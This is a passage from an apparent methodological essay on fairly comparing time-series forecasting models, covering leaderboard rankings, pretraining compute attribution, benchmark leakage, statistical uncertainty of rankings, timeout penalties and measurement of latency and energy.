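On 31 August 2026, Google Research's *TimesFM-3* announcement introduced a model that ranked first on three public benchmarks. By 15 October, t0-gamma from The Forecasting Company had overtaken it, and that day the French company Mistral released Timestral, which overtook both. The table shows selected models on that date, using results that Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) compiled for Mistral in *Timestral*. The GIFT-Eval column gives each model's MASE relative to seasonal naive (lower is better), and the fev-bench column gives the MASE-based skill score (higher is better).

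| Model | Developer | Parameters | GIFT-Eval error | fev-bench skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, largest size | Mistral | 209 million | 0.658 | 39.5% |
| t0-gamma | The Forecasting Company | 256 million | 0.661 | 38.0% |
| TimesFM-3 | Google | 331 million | 0.667 | 37.8% |
| TiRex-2 | NXAI | 83 million | 0.678 or 0.697 | 33.7% |
| Toto 2.0, largest size | Datadog | 2.5 billion | 0.696 | 32.5% |
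| Chronos-2 | Amazon | 120 million | 0.698 | 35.5% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Google | 200 million | 0.705 | 30.2% |

Timestral's typical error is 0.5% lower than t0-gamma's on GIFT-Eval and 2.4% lower on fev-bench. On both benchmarks, it is about 6% lower than that of Chronos-2, which ranked first when Shchur and colleagues introduced fev-bench.

A small average advantage can still be consistent across tasks. The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026) compares an earlier t0 model with TimesFM-3 on fev-bench. TimesFM-3's typical quantile loss was only about 4% lower, but it won 75 of the 100 tasks.

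### What the developers disclose

Developers say more about their training data than about their computation. The TimesFM-3 model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, synthetic data, and GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection minus the datasets that overlap with fev-bench. Together these contain more than a trillion time points. Neither the card nor the announcement gives the device-hours, the number of trial runs or the rule for choosing the released version.

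Petralia and colleagues pretrained Timestral only on synthetic series, then trained it for "substantially fewer steps" on a mixture of synthetic and real data. They don't name the real datasets or give device-hours. They also report, from Amazon's disclosures, that Chronos-2 learned how to use covariates by training on synthetic data alone. A version trained without any real data was only slightly less accurate.

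Academic work can be more specific about pretraining. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) describes pretraining several forecasters on about 47.5 million series with four Nvidia A100 GPUs. To calculate the GPU-hours, a reader also needs to know how long each run took.

The compute needed to train TimesFM-3 can be roughly estimated. Training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, the unit that the network processes. TimesFM-3 makes one token from 32 time points, so a trillion points give about 31 billion tokens, and one pass over them takes about $6 \times 10^{19}$ operations. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 140 hours. Several passes and many abandoned versions could multiply that figure by a hundred or more, but Google did not publish the number of passes or abandoned versions in the announcement or the model card.

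### Tuning before release

Timestral's developers had to choose its width, its number of layers, the length of its patches and the mix of short and long horizons in its training. They also had to tune the synthetic data. Petralia and colleagues put a significant part of their effort into designing the programs that generate it, because the network learns from those series which patterns are likely. Its forecasts will be too uncertain even for regular series if the generated series are too erratic, and overconfident if they are too regular.

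A benchmark that gives a trained network 15 trials and a pretrained forecaster none therefore leaves out the developer's trials. It would also be wrong to count those trials as equivalent to the network's 15. The retailer uses its 15 trials to find settings that suit its own sales, while the developer searches for settings that work on many datasets. The developer's search is more like the work Hyndman and Khandakar put into their automatic ARIMA procedure, which nobody counts as tuning by the user. I think the developer's tuning is a legitimate part of the method as long as it did not use the benchmark's test data.

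That condition is hard to check. During training, developers save many copies of a model's parameters, called checkpoints. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good checkpoints whose benchmark errors vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5% (an invented figure). If the developer picks the one with the lowest error, it will look about 0.9% better than it is, which is more than Timestral's lead over t0-gamma on GIFT-Eval. There is no evidence that Mistral chose its checkpoint this way. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) stresses that all the results come from a single checkpoint. That rules out using a different checkpoint for each benchmark, but Mistral could still have chosen the single checkpoint based on benchmark scores.

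TiRex-2 has different versions for different benchmarks. It has two entries on GIFT-Eval, one labelled "pretrained" and the other "zero-shot", and the pretrained entry's error is 2.8% lower. If the difference comes from the training data, as the labels suggest, the choice of training data affects error by more than the gap between Timestral and TimesFM-3.

Benchmark designers can make developers more likely to select models on test data. Shchur and colleagues offer a 20-task subset of fev-bench for model development because it is quick to run and approximates the full ranking. A developer who uses it to choose between designs is using a fifth of the tasks in the final test. A development set made of other tasks would avoid this.

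The user also still has some settings to tune, such as the length of the look-back window. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, forecast one household's daily electricity use a week ahead. Lengthening the window from 15 to 30 days lowered TiRex's error by 18% and raised TimesFM's by 15%. One household is very little evidence about which window is best, but it shows that the window's length can affect accuracy.

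### Who should pay for pretraining

One position is to count all of a pretrained forecaster's pretraining compute. The compute counted for a network trained for the comparison includes its training and hyperparameter search, so equal treatment means counting the same stages for the pretrained model, no matter who ran them.

The other position is that pretraining is a sunk cost, which nobody can now avoid or recover. The retailer's download causes no further pretraining. If any of the original pretraining should be attributed to the retailer, the share is small because many others use the same model. Shchur and colleagues follow this position in practice, since fev-bench's run times include training networks on the target data but not pretraining.

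Suppose a developer uses 2,000 GPU-hours for the final pretraining run and 18,000 for searches and abandoned versions, at $2 per GPU-hour. Suppose also that the retailer could instead train its own network, using eight GPU-hours for search and training combined, or $16.

| Users sharing the model | Share of the final run ($4,000) | Share of the run and its development ($40,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $400 | $4,000 |
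| 1,000 | $4 | $40 |
| 100,000 | $0.04 | $0.40 |

With 1,000 users, the pretrained forecaster costs less than the network if only the final run is counted, but more if development is counted too. The network's $16 includes its search, so the last column is the consistent comparison. On that basis, the two cost the same at 2,500 users.

Nobody knows in advance how many users will share a model's pretraining compute, and downloads are a poor measure of that number. A model that loses its lead within weeks may have fewer users than its developer hoped. Licences also limit who can use a model. Google released TimesFM-3 for non-commercial use only, so a retailer could not use it to plan stock. Dividing the compute by users may itself be the wrong method, since a retailer with 100,000 products makes far more forecasts than a student with one series. Dividing by forecasts would assign the retailer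 a larger share.

The sunk-cost argument applies to a single download, which doesn't affect how much pretraining happens. It is weaker for thousands of users together, because their demand gives developers a reason to train the next model.

How much pretraining compute to count depends on the purpose of the comparison. A retailer choosing between existing models can ignore past pretraining and count only the compute it will use itself. A company deciding whether to pretrain its own model has to count all the pretraining compute, and so does a researcher who claims that pretraining is a more efficient way to reach a given accuracy. Someone estimating the average footprint of a forecast across all users can divide the pretraining compute among their forecasts. The last three need the developer to publish the total.

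### How benchmark data enters pretraining

Developers collect pretraining data from the same public archives that supply the benchmarks. The effect of this overlap, known as leakage, depends on which part of the data overlaps.

When the last 28 days of the public Walmart sales data are the test period, a model pretrained on only the earlier years has not seen the test values. It can still be compared fairly with a network trained on those years, but its result is no longer zero-shot, and the retailer learns little from it about how the model would forecast products it has never seen. A model pretrained on the last 28 days as well may simply reproduce them.

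Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced which datasets the developers of 22 pretrained models had used and how they had used them. Of the 401 datasets they found, only 6% (about 24) were absent from the training data of all the models. For example, the Australian electricity demand data was used to help train Lag-Llama and Timer, but also to test Chronos and TimesFM zero-shot.

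The 6% figure applies to a comparison of all 22 models at once. More datasets are available for comparing two models, because only those two must not have seen the data. Meyer and colleagues also count a dataset as used even if a developer trained only on its early part and kept the test period separate.

Overlap is hard to trace because the same data circulate under different names. One electricity dataset, "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. Another is a copy of part of the Australian data with every value divided by 1,000.

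Leakage can also be indirect. If a pretraining collection includes Germany's DAX share index through the crash of early 2020, a model can learn when share prices fell and then appear to forecast the same fall in the American S&P 500. Meyer and colleagues tested this with a small transformer trained from scratch on 484 series. In one version the seven share indices in the training data stopped in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Neither version included the S&P 500.

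Up to 1 May 2020, the average error was about 190 index points with the overlapping data and 217 without it. After that date the errors were almost equal, as one would expect if the advantage came from the crash. The version with overlapping data did better in eight of ten runs, but two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. The experiment also covers only one exceptional event, which hit all the markets together.

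Meyer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Madrid's public transport that found a stronger effect. Training on bus, road and train data from the test period lowered the error of metro ridership forecasts by 43%. This is close to the worst case, because almost all the training series were strongly related to metro ridership.

### How much leakage improves a score

Large pretrained models may memorize less than these small experiments suggest. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared two sets of American rain gauges over the same years. They checked day by day that the first set's records were in the training files of the original Chronos models. The second set, from the same network and often a few dozen kilometres away, was not listed in those files.

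The measure was cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the values that occurred. MASE was useless here because about 73% of days were dry, so models of every size forecast a median of zero and scored almost the same.

The gauges in the training data were slightly harder to forecast. After adjusting for this, Yang and colleagues found the data consistent with an advantage from leakage of at most about 5% of cross-entropy, or just under 6% when they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. The limit is this low partly because the observed difference happened to favor gauges outside the training data. The study could reliably have detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more.

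A second experiment suggests why the effect was small. Yang and colleagues inserted copies of rainfall records into a training set and counted how many times a model had to be trained on a record before its forecasts of that record noticeably improved. Most of the models needed between 8 and 80 exposures. Chronos was exposed to each day of a gauge's record only about once during pretraining.

Aksu and colleagues retrained Moirai without GIFT-Eval's data and found that the original model, which had seen some of that data, usually scored better on the affected datasets, especially at long horizons. Yet in Yang and colleagues' experiment, a small Moirai model showed no sign of memorising a record after seeing it 320 times. The original may have gained from learning the datasets' general patterns, or from other differences between the two training collections, without memorising particular values.

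A limit of 5% is reassuring when comparing Chronos-2 with an ensemble of statistical models, because the gap between them on fev-bench is 23%. It cannot settle the order of the leading pretrained models, because their errors differ by only 0.5% to 3%. Comparing the limit with these gaps is only approximate, since cross-entropy and MASE are different measures. The limit also comes from one family of models and one kind of data.

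### Disclosure and replaced scores

Outsiders cannot yet detect leakage reliably. Yang and colleagues tried four detection scores on the rain gauges, and none did better than guessing, although the same scores easily identified records that a model had seen 320 times. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also notes that an unusually low error may mean only that a series is smooth and easy to forecast.

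GIFT-Eval therefore relies on developers to disclose their training data, and flags results where that data overlaps with the test data. Aksu and colleagues also published a separate pretraining collection of about 230 billion data points. Disclosure takes little effort, but it fails if developers don't know what their collections contain. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) describes a check that computes a digital fingerprint of each benchmark series and searches the training data for matches. This finds exact copies under other names, but it would miss a rescaled copy, such as the Australian series divided by 1,000.

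Shchur and colleagues also rely on disclosure for fev-bench, but they go further by replacing a model's scores on every task it has trained on with those of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model with no reported overlap. In their published results, they replaced scores on 28% of tasks for Moirai 2.0, 10% for TimesFM 2.5 and none for Chronos-2. If they dropped the tasks instead, they would have to either score each model on a different set or shrink the benchmark with every new submission.

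The substitution penalises models stronger than Chronos-Bolt and helps weaker ones. If a model's error on ten affected tasks would have been 10% below Chronos-Bolt's without the overlap, its overall error would look about 1% too high. Neither effect changed the published order much. The ranking stayed the same when Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai 2.0 and dropped the ten tasks that overlapped for any other model. The rule also gives developers a reason to keep benchmark data out of training, as Google did for TimesFM-3.

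The two groups disagree about whether the same data at a different frequency counts as overlap. Under fev-bench's rules, a model trained on hourly electricity use has no overlap with a task that uses daily totals of the same data. Meyer and colleagues would count this as indirect leakage. I think they are right if the hourly data covers the test period, because the daily totals can be calculated from it. How much a model gains from this is unknown.

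### Fresh, generated and live data

Meyer and colleagues want benchmark designers, not model developers, to guarantee that training and test data are separate. They propose letting developers train on whatever they like and using only test observations dated after the latest training date of any model in the comparison.

The TIME benchmark uses datasets that had not appeared in earlier evaluations, which reduces the risk that a pretrained model has already seen them. Shchur and colleagues point out that developers could train on these datasets later, so TIME will also come to depend on developers disclosing their training data.

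Testing on newly generated series ensures that no pretrained model has already seen them. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, generated 7,200 series from nine known processes and forecast 12 steps ahead. Across all combinations of process and series length, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, while every statistical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one case. But with at least four seasonal cycles of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3 may have had an advantage from training on similar synthetic series, but the larger drawback of this approach is that generated series are less realistic than data such as actual sales.

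Ebrahim and colleagues also tested 101 real macroeconomic series, using observations from after the models' documented training data, and found no statistically significant differences between TimesFM-3 and the statistical methods. TimesFM-3 has a large lead over statistical models on fev-bench, but the contrast doesn't show that leakage caused that lead. Macroeconomic data are usually monthly or quarterly, and statistical models also do relatively well at those frequencies on fev-bench.

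Even when the test data come from after a model's release, experimenters can still adjust the comparison once they know the outcomes. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), which tests Timestral and Chronos-2 on the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, limits such adjustments by registering the plan beforehand. Newer data may also be easier or harder to forecast than older data, so a model's score can improve or worsen for reasons unrelated to leakage. In Yang and colleagues' study, rainfall after June 2024 was easier to forecast than earlier rainfall, by about twice the difference between their two sets of gauges.

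Live benchmarks collect every forecast before the outcome exists, so the outcome cannot influence the model's training or the experimenter's choices. *Impermanent* (2026) does this with activity on the software site GitHub, and *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) with a range of public data streams. However, a developer may wait months for a result, and models that join at different times are tested on different periods, so a fair comparison can use only the period they share. TS-Arena, another live benchmark, lists many pretrained models but only four simple statistical baselines, such as seasonal naive and a moving average. It omits ARIMA and ETS, so it cannot show whether pretrained models beat competent statistical forecasting.

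The retailer can run a clean test itself. Its sales records are private, so they are unlikely to be in anyone's pretraining data, and it can avoid indirect leakage by testing only on days after the newest candidate's release. For Timestral, that left 51 days by 5 December 2026, enough for one 28-day test period and most of a second. Both would fall in the weeks before Christmas. Waiting longer would give more varied test periods, but by then there would probably be a newer model to test.

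## Repeated runs and the uncertainty of a ranking

Suppose the retailer tests a network it trained and a pretrained forecaster on the same 28 days, and their MASEs are 0.88 and 0.86. A second test might rank them differently, depending on what the retailer changes. It could train the network again from a new random start, repeat the hyperparameter search or test on another month. A benchmark designer, who wants to know which model is better in general, could also repeat the comparison on other companies' data.

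### Four sources of variation

Training is random because a random number generator, started from a number called the seed, sets the network's initial parameters and the order of the training windows. A search adds more variation because it tries random settings and picks a winner from noisy validation errors. Test periods and datasets also differ in difficulty and in which models they suit.

| What the experimenter repeats | Variation measured |
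|---|---|
| Training with new seeds and the same settings | Seed |
| The whole search, then training | Search and seed |
| The test, from other cut-off dates | Test period, plus seed if the network trains again |
| The comparison, on other datasets | Choice of datasets |

Deep learning papers usually repeat only the training. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the variance this leaves out on five image, language and biology tasks. For each source of randomness in training, they trained 200 times, changing only that source. Resampling the data caused the most variance, and changing the initial parameters generally caused less than half as much. The variance across 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each search method was on average about as large as that from the initial parameters.

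None of the five tasks was forecasting, so the proportions may differ for forecasting models. Bouthillier and colleagues also resampled individual examples at random, which would mix past and future in a time series. The nearest equivalent in forecasting is to move the cut-off date.

An automatic ARIMA function has no seed, so it gives the same point forecasts whenever it runs on the same data. Its score is still uncertain because a different test month would give a different error. *TACTIS* (Drouin, Marcotte and Chapados, 2022) compared a new transformer network with other models at six successive retraining dates. It measured error with a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. On solar power data with a reading every ten minutes, ARIMA's error was 0.994 with a standard error of 0.216, more than a fifth of the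 score. Nearly all of ARIMA's uncertainty came from the dates, whereas a network's results also differ because each comes from a new training run.

### The standard error of an average

If $k$ independent runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Jerome and Simon fine-tuned pretrained forecasters with LoRA on 30 datasets. They report that the standard deviation of MASE across seeds averaged 0.058 when training data were scarce. With three runs, the standard error of the mean MASE on one dataset is therefore $0.058/\sqrt{3} = 0.033$. For an average over 30 datasets it is $0.033/\sqrt{30}$, or about 0.006, if the errors are independent and the standard deviation across seeds is the same on every dataset.

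The second condition fails here. In the worst case Jerome and Simon found, the standard deviation was 0.97. One such dataset alone would give the 30-dataset average a standard error of $0.97/(30\sqrt{3}) = 0.019$, three times the figure above. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. A 95% confidence interval based on three runs extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, compared with about two with many runs.

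The figure of 0.006 also reflects only the variation between seeds. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 0.20 across datasets (an invented figure), the standard error of the average gap over 30 datasets would be 0.037, and extra seeds would hardly reduce it.

To compare two models, Bouthillier and colleagues give a threshold for the gap between their averages:

$$z_{0.05}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{k}}, \qquad z_{0.05} = 1.645.$$

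Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations between runs of the two models. If the standard deviation were 0.058 for the retailer's network and zero for the pretrained forecaster, the threshold with three runs would be 0.055. It would take 23 runs of the network to lower the threshold to the retailer's gap of 0.02, and the result would still apply only to that one month.

The formula assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated, which is usually wrong when both forecast the same days. On the solar data, ETS had an error of 0.678 with a standard error of 0.097. Under this assumption, the gap of 0.316 between ARIMA and ETS has a standard error of 0.24, so chance could easily explain it. But an unusually cloudy week may raise both models' errors. Calculating the gap at each date and averaging the six gaps would remove this shared difficulty. Neighbouring weeks also resemble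 each other, so six dates give less information than six independent tests. Drouin and colleagues allowed for this with the Newey–West correction, which made their standard errors larger.

Even a real gap between two models may be too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that model A would beat model B in a new run of each. They accept A as better only if the confidence interval for this probability lies entirely above 50% and extends above 75%. In simulations with 50 runs per model, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful improvements and had about 5% false positives. Comparing one run of each model and requiring a gap the size of a typical published improvement missed about 75% and had about 10% false positives.

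### Repeating the whole search

A tuned network's accuracy depends on both the hyperparameter search and the final training run. An experimenter who searches once and retrains the best setting with ten random seeds learns how much that setting's results vary, but another search might have found a better or worse setting. To measure how much the whole tuned method varies, the experimenter has to repeat the search too.

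With $T$ trials per search, running the full search $k$ times takes about $kT$ trainings, whereas searching once and then retraining $k$ times takes about $T+k$. For the retailer's 40-trial search with $k=10$, that is about 400 trainings versus 50.

Retraining is cheaper but gives less information, because all the runs share the same chosen setting. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one run and $\rho$ the correlation between runs, Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of the average as

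$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks as $k$ grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.058$ and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, the mean of 100 retrainings has a standard error of 0.026, compared with 0.006 for 100 independent runs. With this correlation, no number of retrainings can give a more precise mean than five independent runs would.

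A practical substitute for repeating the hyperparameter search is to search once and then vary every other random element in each retraining. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, 100 retrainings that changed only the initial parameters were never more informative than about two full repetitions, each with its own search. When the data split, the data order and all other random elements also changed, the retrainings were as informative as 2 to 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. A hundred full repetitions took 1,070 hours, while one search with a hundred retrainings took 21 hours. Forecasting studies can use the same method by changing the seed and the cut-off date together.

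If the search was random, the experimenter can also regroup its finished trials into smaller searches, as Cooper and colleagues did with their optimisers. Full repetition takes almost no extra work with automatic ARIMA, because the function searches for new orders each time the experimenter calls it at a new cut-off.

### The mean, the best and the worst run

Once there are several runs of each setting, the experimenter has to summarise them, and the summary can decide the winner. Here are five invented validation errors for each of three settings of a network:

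| Setting | Five runs | Best | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 1.08 | **0.80** | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| Q | 0.82, 0.83, 0.84, 0.85, 0.96 | 0.82 | **0.86** | 0.96 |
| R | 0.87, 0.87, 0.88, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 | **0.90** |

The mean is the natural default because it estimates what a user can expect from one ordinary training run. But one failed run can dominate it, as probably happened with TimeMixer on the exchange-rate data in Brigato and colleagues' experiment.

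Reporting only the best run makes a method look better than it is, just as reporting the lowest validation error in a search does. If errors are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.058, the lowest error is on average 0.049 below the mean with three runs and 0.067 below it with five. Reporting the best of five is fair only if users would also train five networks and keep the one with the lowest validation error, and if the comparison counts the compute used to train all five.

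The worst run matters to a company that retrains automatically and has nobody to check each new network. If one training run in five goes wrong, a retailer that retrains every week will have about ten bad weeks a year. To choose hyperparameters for each network and dataset, Drouin and colleagues (2022) drew 50 random settings and trained each five times. They discarded any setting with a failed run and kept the one whose worst run had the lowest validation error. They did this because some settings trained unstably, and they thought a real user would want to avoid the instability.

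This took 250 trainings for each network on each dataset, or 5,000 for four networks and five datasets. The same number of trainings would have been enough to try 250 settings once each, but an unstable setting might then have won through one lucky run. The worst score from five runs is also noisy, and it gets worse with more runs, so every model needs the same number of runs.

Drouin and colleagues did not strictly apply the protocol to their own network, TACTiS. After the search, they at least doubled one of its layer widths, to a value outside the range they had searched, because narrow layers had slowed its training in small experiments. The version they tested was therefore not the one the search had selected. They also let TACTiS train for up to three days without the limit on epochs that applied to the other networks. They disclose both changes.

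### How a few datasets can make many methods win

A small collection of datasets can favour almost any method. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, ranked 13 methods on 13 datasets, then looked for the subsets on which each method ranked highest. A researcher free to pick any of the 715 possible sets of four datasets could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. With three datasets, the figures rose to 54% and 92%.

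Choosing which datasets to include could most easily make the neural networks look better than they were. Two of them, Informer and a convolutional network called TCN, ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth depending on the dataset. TCN could still come first on a selection of six datasets. ETS and the network N-HiTS shared the best median rank, but ETS's rank varied less.

These percentages show what a determined researcher could do, not how often researchers do it. An honest researcher can also choose a few unrepresentative datasets by accident. Roque and colleagues found that going from three datasets to six lowered the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. Four datasets are too few even for a simple test at the usual 5% level, because if two methods are equally good, a given one will win on all four about 6% of the time.

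### Resampling the tasks

With 100 tasks, an experimenter can estimate how much a ranking depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. Shchur and colleagues do this for fev-bench with a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the benchmark, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the two models' win rate against each other and the average reduction in error from one to the other.
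3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

"Paired" means that both models' errors on a task stay together when tasks are resampled. Suppose model A has errors of 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 on three tasks and model B has 0.55, 1.1 and 2.2. The tasks differ in difficulty, but A's error is about 9% lower on each, so every paired resample gives the same 9% difference. If the experimenter drew tasks separately for A and B, B would sometimes get easier tasks and appear better.

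Under the quantile loss, the intervals put Chronos-2 clearly ahead of every other model in the published comparison. TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 came next, with win rates against all models of 83.3% and 79.6%, but Shchur and colleagues could not establish which was better. They reduced error relative to seasonal naive by an average of 42.6% and 42.2%. Under MASE, TimesFM 2.5 had the slightly larger reduction, at 30.2% compared with 30.0% for TiRex. The evidence does not support ranking either model above the other, even though a table has to list one of them first.

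A model needs to win roughly 60 of 100 tasks against a rival before a 95% interval excludes an even split. This threshold can mislead when many models are compared. The 21 models in fev-bench form 210 pairs, and about ten of those pairs would show a significant difference by chance even if all the models were equally good.

The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the bootstrap treats the tasks as independent. Fifteen of them come from one collection of cloud-monitoring data, and the same electricity-transformer records appear at four frequencies. A model that does well on one task in such a group is likely to do well on the others. Resampling whole groups of related tasks would account for this. The bootstrap also reuses a fixed table of errors, so the intervals leave out any variation in the trained networks' results from using another seed or search.

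### When a time limit becomes an accuracy penalty

fev-bench gives a model seasonal naive scores on tasks it fails to finish, so a slow model appears inaccurate in the results. The ensemble of statistical models exceeded the six-hour limit on some tasks, as did ARIMA on four and ETS on three. DeepAR's training failed on three tasks, and TabPFN-TS ran out of memory on one.

The penalty depends on how often the model fails. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the error ratios, and a failure counts as a ratio of 1. If a model's error is 0.8 times that of seasonal naive on every task it finishes, four failures in 100 tasks raise the geometric mean to $0.8^{0.96} = 0.807$, which lowers the skill score only from 20% to 19.3%. Thirty failures would lower it to 14.5%.

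The same rule raises the score of a model that is less accurate than seasonal naive. ETS has a skill score of −26.8% under the quantile loss, but it would have scored about −27.7% if it had finished the three failed tasks with its usual error.

The penalty also depends on the hardware and the number of series. At fev-bench's median speeds on a 16-core machine, one set of forecasts for the retailer's 100,000 products would take about 5.6 hours with ARIMA and 41 hours with the ensemble. Under a six-hour limit, ARIMA would just finish, while the ensemble would get the seasonal naive score however accurate its forecasts were. On a machine with eight times as many cores, the ensemble might finish in time and rank above ARIMA.

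Drouin and colleagues limited ARIMA to 30 minutes per series. If the fit took longer or gave absurd values, they used a simpler model with no seasonal cycle. On solar data, which follow a strong daily cycle, this simpler model could easily do worse than seasonal naive. ARIMA's poor score there may therefore be partly due to the time limit.

Leaving out the missing tasks for the failed model alone would be no fairer, because the slowest tasks may also be unusually hard or easy. An experimenter can instead report the number and cause of the failures, the score with the substitute forecasts, and a second score on the tasks that every model finished. If users would switch to seasonal naive after six hours, the first score describes the accuracy they would get. The second score is better evidence of the method's own accuracy.

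### Equally accurate models with different forecasts

Researchers usually repeat runs to measure how much the errors vary, but the forecasts can vary far more than the errors do. Albini and colleagues trained each kind of network with ten seeds and several hyperparameter settings, then kept every model whose validation MASE was within 5% of the best. On average across the datasets, at least one of these models predicted a rise and another a fall at 80% of the steps.

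That figure partly reflects the number of models, since a group of a hundred or more will often include one that disagrees with the rest. On average, 20% of models went against the majority, which is a more informative measure. For one week of Bitcoin prices, 75 of 173 models predicted a rise and 98 a fall. This split is less surprising given that none of the models could forecast the price well. Even the best model's error on Bitcoin was 2.67 times the seasonal naive method's error on past data.

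Electricity demand is easier to forecast, and the disagreement there matters more in practice. In one forecast for Queensland, 165 of 332 models put the peak in the evening and 167 put it the next morning. A grid operator deciding when to have extra generators ready would get a different answer depending on which model it happened to deploy.

A tolerance of 5% is wide compared with the gaps between models on current leaderboards. On GIFT-Eval, for example, Timestral, t0-gamma and TimesFM-3 are all within 2% of each other. However, Albini and colleagues did not test pretrained forecasters, which may agree more closely. Some of the networks within the 5% may also be slightly better than others, so more test data could narrow the choice.

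To choose between such models, the operator can check how well each one timed past peaks. Averaging their forecasts, the usual way to handle disagreement, can fail here. If normal demand is 100 and half the models predict a peak of 140 in the morning while the other half predict it in the evening, the average forecast has two peaks of 120, which none of the models predicted.

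## Measuring and reporting training time, inference latency and energy

When two forecasters are about equally accurate, the one that uses fewer resources is usually the better choice. But resource use can be measured in several ways, including elapsed time, number of devices and electricity, and these measures often give different rankings. An experimenter who reports only one may, even by accident, pick the measure that makes a favourite model look best.

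| Measure | Meaning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time on the clock from start to finish | How many devices were running |
| Device-hours | Number of devices times the hours each ran | How fast and how busy the devices were |
| Arithmetic operations (FLOPs) | Additions and multiplications the model performs | Time spent moving data and waiting |
| Parameter count | How many learned numbers the model contains | How often the model uses each one |
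| Peak memory | The most memory in use at any moment | How long the run takes |
| Energy | Average power times running time, in watt-hours | The price and carbon content of the electricity |
| Latency | Time from a request to its forecast | How many requests the machine can process together |
| Throughput | Forecasts per second when processing many together | How long any one request waits |

*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) points out that running time on rented machines is proportional to the bill. The advantage of operation counts is that anyone can calculate them without knowing the hardware. But researchers don't all define an operation the same way, and the count excludes the time a machine spends fetching numbers from memory or passing them between devices.

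Parameter count is a poor guide to speed. *The Framework Tax* (2023) gives the example of weight tying, in which parts of a network share parameters. This reduces the number of parameters but not the number of operations.

Peak memory determines whether a model can run. A network with 200 million four-byte parameters needs 0.8 GB just to store them. Training it with the Adam optimiser takes at least four times as much memory, because the software also stores a gradient and two running averages for every parameter.

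### How two measures can rank models in opposite order

Suppose the retailer compares two networks on the same graphics card. Both read 56 days of sales and forecast the next 28. One is a recurrent network that processes one day at a time, so it takes 84 steps. The other is a transformer that processes all 84 days at once, as six patches of 14 days.

A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each step or patch. The recurrent network has 1 million parameters and processes 84 steps, so one forecast takes 84 × 2 million = 168 million operations. The transformer has 20 million parameters and processes 6 patches, so it takes 6 × 40 million = 240 million. A card that performs 10 trillion operations per second would finish this arithmetic in 0.017 milliseconds for the recurrent network and 0.024 milliseconds for the transformer.

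The forecasts take much longer than that because the card needs time to start each step and has to wait for the previous one. If this overhead is 0.2 milliseconds per step, it adds up to about 17 milliseconds for the recurrent network. The transformer has six layers, and at 0.5 milliseconds each, its overhead is only 3 milliseconds. For a batch of $n$ series, the total time is roughly

$$t(n) = a + bn,$$

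where $a$ is the overhead and $b$ the arithmetic time per series. Latency is $t(1)$ and throughput is $n/t(n)$.

| | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | **1 million** | 20 million |
| Operations per forecast | **168 million** | 240 million |
| Latency for one request | 17 ms | **3 ms** |
| Throughput in batches of 10,000 | **54,000 per second** | 41,000 per second |

The transformer needs 43% more operations but processes a single request more than five times as fast. The recurrent network is faster for batches of more than about 1,900 series, because all the series in a batch share the overhead. The transformer would suit a web page that forecasts one product on request, and the recurrent network a nightly run over 100,000 products. Real cards rarely reach their full speed, so the actual crossover would be at a different batch size.

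In *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021), Dehghani and colleagues showed that such reversals occur between real networks. They concluded that no single measure of efficiency is sufficient, and that reporting only operation counts or only parameter counts can mislead.

### A procedure for timing forecasts

The obvious way to time a forecast is to read the clock, run the model and read the clock again. On a GPU this can give a time that is far too short, because the program hands the work to the card and carries on before the card has finished. A sound procedure has more steps:

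1. Record the machine, the number of processor cores in use, the software versions and the number format. Arithmetic with 16-bit numbers is usually faster than with 32-bit numbers.
2. Start a new process and time it until the first forecast is ready. This is the cold start.
3. Make about 20 untimed forecasts as a warm-up. Early requests are slow because the software is still compiling code and reserving memory.
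4. Start the clock, request one forecast, make the program wait until the GPU has finished, and stop the clock. Repeat this for several hundred different series.
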